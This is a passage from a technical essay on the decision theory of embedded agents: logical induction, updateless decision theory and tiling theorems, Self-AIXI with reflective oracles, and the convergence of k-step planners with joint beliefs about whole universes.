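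The restriction on traders produces this trust. Suppose the inductor keeps charging 80 cents for a ticket on φ, with a refund unless the later price exceeds 95 cents. A trader can buy the ticket and wait. If the later price exceeds 95 cents, the trader sells the ticket and earns at least 15 cents. Otherwise the trader gets the refund and loses nothing. No quick trader can profit from this indefinitely, so the inductor must eventually raise its price to about 95 cents.

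The gradual rise of I avoids a paradox. Let φ be the sentence "on day m, this sentence will have a probability below 0.5". If the inductor knew that the later probability would be exactly 0.5, it could conclude that φ is false and would rightly disagree with its later self. If it knows only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns φ a probability of roughly 0.5. It therefore trusts its later self as long as it knows its later beliefs only to limited precision.

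*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction, also describes a property close to van Fraassen's reflection principle. A logical inductor does not expect its later beliefs to be wrong, on balance, in any particular direction. Unlike the usual Bayesian version, this property covers changes in belief that come from thinking as well as from new evidence.

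### Accurate forecasts of unwanted actions

None of this makes the swimmer jump. Suppose the swimmer is a logical inductor that gives itself a 40% chance of swimming if it jumps, and expects to give the same estimate tomorrow. It trusts tomorrow's estimate, so it has no reason to revise today's. Traders can't make money by correcting the estimate either, because bets on what the swimmer would do after a jump are refunded as long as it stays on the shore.

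An agent can also predict its action correctly and still want to prevent it. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that does not yet know some value but knows that it will take ten dollars whatever the value turns out to be. The agent might still want to commit in advance to taking five. This can happen when others respond to how it would behave in cases that never arise, as in poker, where a player may accept a loss to avoid revealing whether he has a good hand. An agent in this position would prefer to replace its own decision theory.

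### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Demski and colleagues divide an agent's life into agent-moments, each making a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to make any of a specified set of modifications to the other. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier agent-moments trust later ones when the available modifications could remove those properties. The properties then repeat over time, like tiles across a floor.

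A swimmer that doubts itself fails this test. Suppose it can rewire itself before jumping so that it is certain to swim. Jumping after the rewiring is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5, and jumping without the rewiring is worth 0.4 by its own estimate. It therefore prefers to modify its later self, although it would have swum without the modification.

The agents that Demski and colleagues study use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In the standard example, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, but before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10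 = $45. The updateless agent therefore pays.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. In a situation o, it takes

the action a that maximises E[u | the agent's response to o is a],

where u is the agent's utility and the expectation uses its original prior. A later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues easily prove that UDT 1.1 tiles, provided that the world rewards agents only for their behaviour. They find the result unsatisfying because a single choice settles everything, so no decision has to trust another. They want the earlier agent-moment to trust the later one without knowing exactly what it will do, a requirement they call the Vingean Principle.

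UDT 1.0 meets this requirement better, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to its other press being green, and treats the two presses as independent, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q). When q is below 1/3, it presses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10, because it thought its other press was unlikely to be green.

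### What the tiling theorem assumes

The main result for UDT 1.0 is that it never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one. Demski and colleagues prove this from five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification. A self-modifying action fixes the agent's response in exactly one other situation, and that response cannot itself be a self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness. Fixing a response is worth the same as pretending to fix it when the agent would respond that way in any case.
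- Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent gives probability 1 to the statement that its action is whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, though it need not know which action that is.
- Action Coordination. The agent is certain that the response UDT 1.0 picks for one situation also belongs to the best pair of responses for two situations.
- Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent values giving "whichever response belongs to the best pair" at least as highly as it values the best pair itself.

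By Fine-Grained Fairness, the swimmer values rewiring itself and jumping as much as jumping when it would swim anyway, which is worth 1. Jumping and swimming is also the best pair of responses. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the swimmer must value jumping and then giving the response from the best pair, whatever that is, at 1 or more. Action Coordination lets us replace that response with the one UDT 1.0 would pick in the water. The swimmer is already certain that it follows UDT 1.0, so we can drop the condition that it gives this response. It therefore values jumping without rewiring at 1 or more, and the rewiring gains nothing.

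Knowledge of Decision Procedure plays the same role as prior weight in Wyeth's argument. It resembles self-trust with δ = 0, because the agent assigns probability 1 to following its rule, and conditioning on any action it considers possible leaves that probability unchanged. A jump can therefore change the swimmer's view of what the rule recommends, but not its certainty that it follows the rule. This is an advantage over Wyeth's self-hypothesis, which contains the exact action probabilities of πS and so is ruled out by such a jump. But the advantage lasts only while the agent is unsure what its rule will recommend. Once it is certain that the rule recommends staying, a jump has probability zero and the value of jumping is undefined.

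An agent can also be certain that it will follow a rule without expecting the rule to do well. A swimmer that was certain of following UDT 1.0, but had not worked out what it recommends in the water, could think there was a 60% chance that it recommends sinking. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out. Lemma 1 in Wyeth's broken proof was supposed to show that the agent does not badly underestimate a good first action, and Demski and colleagues assume something very similar. Their assumption almost violates their own Vingean Principle. They admit that it is strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

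Action Coordination also excludes a relevant case, in which an updateless swimmer's original prior makes it nearly certain that it will stay on the shore. The swimmer judges its response to the water by that prior, so swimming and sinking have nearly the same expected value, because the choice will almost never matter. If the swimmer is completely certain that it will stay on the shore, the two options tie, and UDT 1.0 may pick either.

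### Wyeth's objections to updateless agents

Wyeth accepts that a capable agent would make itself updateless about its future decisions if it could. In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, from July 2025, he denies that it should also ignore what it already knows. Suppose a predictor offers an agent $10 if a coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the predictor offers $1,000, but only if the agent would have refused the $10. Before the flip, refusing is worth $500 on average and accepting only $5. But Wyeth thinks the agent does best to take the $10 if it already knows that the coin landed tails when it first hears of the offer.

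Wyeth objects most strongly to agents that start from a prior over all possible universes. Such an agent might give up resources here to benefit universes its designers know are imaginary. Wyeth calls this a tax, and he would count it as an alignment failure even in an otherwise successful agent, because evidence never removes the influence of its prior and its beliefs never merge with ours. In an earlier post, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, he extended the complaint to mathematics. An agent that defers to its first beliefs about logic as well as about the world could follow a bad strategy for ever because it was once wrong about a calculation.

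The usual argument for building updateless agents is that other agents would want to become updateless anyway, so designers might as well build them that way from the start. Wyeth answers that designers want an agent that succeeds in the real world, and that such an agent should learn a good deal before it makes irreversible commitments. He thinks agents should keep updating at least until they know more than we do. Until then, designers could deny the agent the means to modify itself, or give it a prior that makes it wary of doing so.

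Demski had already conceded part of this in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a post from 2024. He accepted that an updateless agent with a broad prior will probably not learn, and proposed that at step t the agent should act on the beliefs it had at some earlier step f(t), where f grows without limit. If f(t) were half of t, for example, the agent would use its beliefs from step 50 at step 100. It could still keep recent commitments, but no early mistake would last forever. It is hard to choose how fast f should grow, because mistakes last longer if f grows slowly, and if it grows quickly the agent gives up the commitments that updatelessness was meant to secure.

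A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubted that learning was the problem. In the commenter's view, working out what our priors should be is a task for philosophy, and an agent with the right prior would not need a separate rule to make it learn.

Demski and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that an updateless agent often behaves as if it had updated. They change the $10 and $100 example so that the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice flips. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular flips, the agent should use them, and refuse to pay when heads is more than 10/11 likely. If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what the flips showed. An updateless agent thus ignores evidence only when its response to that evidence affects what happens in other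 possible cases. This answers the objection that it cannot learn but does not remove Wyeth's tax, which arises when a very broad prior makes too many imaginary cases count.

### The price of each kind of trust

Logical induction is computable, unlike Wyeth's reflective oracle, but its guarantees hold only in the limit. Wyeth complains that the best proposals of this kind outperform every polynomial-time method but take exponential time themselves. Demski and colleagues hoped to build an updateless agent on logical induction, but found that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, which makes them a poor basis for lifelong commitments. The inductor also assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence listing all those probabilities is too long to be one of them. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto produced a version of UDT that Demski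 and colleagues do not consider very good, and it did not produce a tiling theorem.

The tiling theorem requires an agent to have expectations about its own expectations. A known framework could handle this without contradiction, but it is not computationally feasible either.

Wyeth also objects that agents that tile assume away a central problem of embedded agency, that an agent may not control what its later selves do. Demski and colleagues leave hardware out of their description of the agent, assuming that it runs the software faithfully, but in the radioactive room the hardware does not. A robot that gives probability 1 to following its rule has the same blind spot as a sequential planner. If it remembers making a wrong move, it can only conclude that its rule recommended that move.

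## Self-predicting agents with consistent beliefs, August 2025 to 2026

A self-predicting agent can learn its own policy only if its initial beliefs give that policy some weight. The 2023 proof for Self-AIXI assumed this but gave no example. In August 2025, Wyeth and colleagues gave an example of such beliefs, and a group at Google did the same for joint beliefs three months later. In both cases, the agent comes to predict itself correctly along the path it takes, but this does not ensure that it acts well. The Google group also proved that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead can keep falling short of the best policy, even as judged by its own beliefs.

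### A self-model that includes its own agent

Since we cannot simply add πS to the self-model's class afterwards, Wyeth and colleagues fix the class first. They take every policy that a program with a given reflective oracle can carry out, build ζ over that class, and then work out πS. If a program with that oracle can carry out πS, the class already contains it.

For this to help, ζ has to dominate the class, meaning that for every policy π in the class there is a constant c > 0 such that ζ gives any sequence of actions at least c times the probability that π gives it. In an ordinary mixture, c can be the prior weight of π. Definition 29 of the paper requires only dominance, which is enough to limit the total loss to the usual log2(1/c) bits.

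For weights that favour short programs, like Solomonoff's, a program can compute ever closer lower bounds but not how far these are from the true values. The weights also usually add up to less than 1, so the mixture leaves some probability unassigned. The probability of the next action is the mixture's probability for the history including that action, divided by its probability for the history before it. If we have only lower bounds on both, raising the bound on the second probability lowers the ratio. A program that draws actions at random cannot use estimates that may later fall, because it cannot take back probability it has already given to an action.

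The solution is a program Q that can refer to its own text. Q approximates the first number from below. In place of the second, it uses the probability that the oracle assigns to Q's own past output after distributing any probability Q left unassigned. Q gets this value by querying the oracle about its own program, without running a copy of itself, so there is no infinite regress.

Suppose the class contains only "always left", with weight 0.4, and "left half the time", with weight 0.2. At the first step, Q goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.1, and produces nothing with probability 0.4. The oracle might distribute that 0.4 by raising left to 0.7 and right to 0.3. After a left turn, Q divides by 0.7, so it goes left again with probability (0.4 + 0.05)/0.7, or about 0.643, which the oracle can only raise. Two left turns therefore have a probability of at least 0.7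 × 0.643 = 0.45, the same as under the incomplete mixture. The 0.7 cancels out, as would any other number the oracle could have chosen. The completed self-model therefore never assigns a sequence less probability than the mixture does, so it dominates the class, to which it also belongs.

The argument also requires πS to belong to the class. When ψ and ζ are both oracle programs, another oracle program can estimate the value of each action to any desired precision. The agent then compares its actions by querying the oracle, as in the 2016 construction, so it can choose even when actions are exactly tied. This makes πS an oracle program. By Theorem 31, the class contains a version of πS, so ζ gives it a positive share. An agent that broke ties by another rule might fall outside the class.

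Theorem 30 is a weaker version in which only the policies use the oracle. The designer then needs to get a suitable mixture of environments from elsewhere, and we know of no procedure for listing all the environments one would naturally want to include. Theorem 31 avoids this problem by letting policies and environments share one oracle. That oracle has to handle actions and percepts separately so that it never assigns an action's missing probability to a percept.

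### What "limit-computable" adds

A number is limit-computable if a program can print an endless series of guesses that converge to it, even with no known bound on the error. The 2016 paper showed that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists when programs output only 0 or 1. Wyeth and colleagues extend this result to any finite set of symbols, so the result covers agents with many actions and percepts. With such an oracle, the probabilities with which πS acts are also limit-computable, so an ordinary computer could approximate this version of Self-AIXI. This conclusion depends on the choice of oracle, because some reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

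The construction closes the gap in the first half of the 2023 proof, so Self-AIXI's forecasts provably merge with its behaviour and the gain from one greedy step goes to zero. The second half still needs the off-policy condition, which Wyeth and colleagues set aside in a footnote as "technical and slightly unnatural". Without that condition, a swimmer whose beliefs come from this construction could stay on the shore forever and predict this perfectly.

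Dominance is also much weaker than self-trust. If c were 2^−1000, the agent could still learn to predict itself, but it might begin with almost no confidence that it follows πS.

### Beliefs about whole universes

Working independently of Wyeth, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also reached the idea of a joint belief with a grain of truth. They call a joint hypothesis about actions and percepts a "universe", and an agent that updates a mixture of universes an "embedded Bayesian agent". They are mainly interested in groups of agents that learn about one another, where an agent has to model itself to predict others who are predicting it.

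Their one-step planner follows the same rule as Wyeth's πS. They also describe a sequential planner with the same kind of belief. It also learns to predict its own actions, but does not use those predictions when it plans.

They point out that changing an embedded agent's prior may change its choices, and so change the universe it has to predict. Its designer therefore cannot write down the true universe first and then make sure that the prior includes it. Ordinary learners do not face this complication, because changing the prior of an agent like AIXI leaves its environment the same.

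A joint belief can also connect the agent's policy with its environment. Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection for a policy π and an environment ν by

log2( w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ),

where w(π, ν) is the prior weight of the pair, and w(π) and w(ν) are the total weights of all universes that contain π and all that contain ν. Suppose the pair has a weight of 2^−10, and π and ν have total weights of 2^−8 each. The connection is then worth 6 bits. The agent's total expected loss on actions and percepts is at most 10 bits with the joint belief, compared with a limit of 16 bits for two separate beliefs with the same total weights.

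These are only upper limits, so the joint belief may do no better in a particular universe, but on average over the prior it never does worse. If the prior makes no connection between policies and environments, the one-step planner acts exactly like Self-AIXI. But a prior that favours short programs always makes some connections, whichever programming language is used, because a universe whose parts resemble each other has a shorter description. Wyeth had called the difference between the two designs an inductive bias, and this is a way to measure it.

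Wyeth also expected the connection to matter when an agent plays against copies of itself. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Meulemans and colleagues use, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose an agent assigns probability α to its opponent being an exact copy, and otherwise expects the opponent's move to be unrelated to its own. Cooperating earns the agent 1 more than defecting against a copy and 1 less against any other opponent, so the expected gain from cooperating is 2α − 1, and the agent cooperates if α is above one half. An agent with separate beliefs can behave in the same way only if it believes that its own move causes the other player's.

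### An oracle for a single predictor

To give these agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues first adapt the reflective-oracle construction to universes, then offer an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. A reflective oracle answers questions about any program that may consult it. The new oracle answers only questions about the forecasts of the mixture ξ, such as whether ξ gives the next bit more than a 70% chance of being 1. The programs in the mixture may also put such questions to the oracle, so the definition is again circular. In this example, the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly 70%. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists, but they do not know whether there is only one for each prior.

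The two oracles treat computations that never finish differently. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. A reflective oracle can split the remaining 0.5 between the two outputs in any way, so its probability of a 1 can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. The inductor counts only the 0.3 and the 0.2. This is closer to Solomonoff's original method, in which programs that never finish contribute nothing. Wyeth places the inductor about halfway between his own construction and logical induction.

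Joint AIXI's forecasts could fail for certain sequences of actions because its belief was missing some probability. Those actions came from outside the agent's class of hypotheses, so the same failure does not occur here. If the mixture includes both an embedded agent's own program and its environment, the agent's forecasts merge with what really happens, even though some probability is missing.

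However, the existence proof requires a program to set a limit on its questions about a bit of output before it asks the first one. Ten questions are enough to find one of the inductor's forecasts to within about a thousandth, since each answer halves the range. But finding the exact value of an action can take infinitely many questions. An agent that uses the inductor can therefore plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and only approximately. All such agents must also share one prior, whereas agents that use a reflective oracle can have different ones.

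Meulemans and colleagues present the inductor as an alternative with its own drawbacks. The reflective oracle is still better for a one-step planner that needs exact values. They prove that, with this oracle, any planner that looks at least one step ahead belongs to its own class of universes. This result is the counterpart of Theorem 31 for a joint belief.

### Planning a fixed number of steps ahead

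Catt and colleagues gave an attractive explanation of why Self-AIXI should end up planning well, and Meulemans and colleagues extend it to joint beliefs. At first, the agent improves on its predicted behaviour by one step of planning. The self-model learns to predict these improvements, so its predictions include that step, and the agent's present choice adds another. The self-model then learns to predict two steps, and so on.

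The explanation works only when the self-model has something to learn from. Meulemans and colleagues say their agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in. To evaluate an action, an agent rules out every deterministic universe in which it does something else, then averages the rewards in those that remain. Suppose a swimmer gives probability 0.9 to a universe in which it stays ashore, 0.02 to one in which it jumps and swims, and 0.08 to one in which it jumps and sinks. With the usual rewards of 0.5 for staying, 1 for crossing and 0 for drowning, jumping looks worth 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. The swimmer therefore stays, and its confidence in the universe in which it stays rises from 0.9 to 1.

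They conclude that such agents "end up living" in a universe with high rewards. In this example, the universe is only as good as the swimmer's doubts allow. The swimmer gave it a prior weight of 0.9 and predicts it perfectly, so neither a grain of truth nor a large share of the prior is enough to guarantee high rewards.

Planning further ahead can help. A k-step planner chooses the best course for its next k actions, starting with the present one, and uses its self-model only to predict later actions. A two-step planner would assume that it makes the best choice in the water, so it would jump. But suppose the swimmer must also choose, halfway across, whether to carry on. The two-step planner must predict that choice from its self-model, and if it expects to give up and drown, it stays on the shore.

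Meulemans and colleagues prove that k-step planners converge to the best policy under their own beliefs if the off-policy condition holds. They also prove that the condition can fail. For every fixed k, there is a computable environment and a universal prior favouring short programs with which the agent never converges to that policy, even though the prior includes the true universe. The result covers both of their oracles and also Self-AIXI, where k is 1. They credit Wyeth with indicating the failure of Self-AIXI at about the same time, without a rigorous proof.

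Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition fails only in exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues regard the conjecture as disproved, because the class of all programs is as standard as any in this field. I think that conclusion is slightly too strong.

The proof depends on the choice of programming language used to define "short", so it does not show how often the condition fails under ordinary choices.

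### Letting the horizon grow

The off-policy condition becomes unnecessary if the agent plans further and further ahead. Meulemans and colleagues let k grow without limit and let the errors in the agent's calculations shrink to zero. After some time, with high probability, the agent's forecasts are almost exactly right along its actual path, and its policy is nearly optimal under its own beliefs. This holds whether the agent uses the inductor or a reflective oracle.

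The reason is discounting. A k-step planner uses its self-model only for rewards at least k steps away, and these have a total weight of γ^k. However wrong the self-model is, the agent misjudges an action by at most γ^k, so it loses at most that much with each choice. Over all later choices, these losses add up to at most γ^k/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this is about 0.05 when k is 50 and about 0.0003 when k is 100.

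This bound does not depend on what the self-model predicts. The agent performs well according to its own beliefs because it relies less and less on predictions of its later choices, and in the limit it becomes a sequential planner. It then no longer needs self-trust, but it has to do the kind of search that Self-AIXI was meant to replace. With two actions and two possible percepts at each step, a 50-step plan has about 10^30 branches. Even with k = 2, the robot in the radioactive room would keep going back in, as AIXI does.

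Being close to the best policy under one's own beliefs is also a weak requirement. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, when agents are unsure how their world rewards them, any set of deterministic policies can be the best response to some beliefs that fit everything the agents observe. The two matching-pennies players who never risked deviating held beliefs of this kind. Meulemans and colleagues suggest more active exploration as a remedy but leave it to future work for agents with joint beliefs.

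Kim and Lee's agents do explore. AIQI's random actions give it a record of its own behaviour. Even without a separate self-model, it needs this record because the reward that follows an action depends on what the agent does next.
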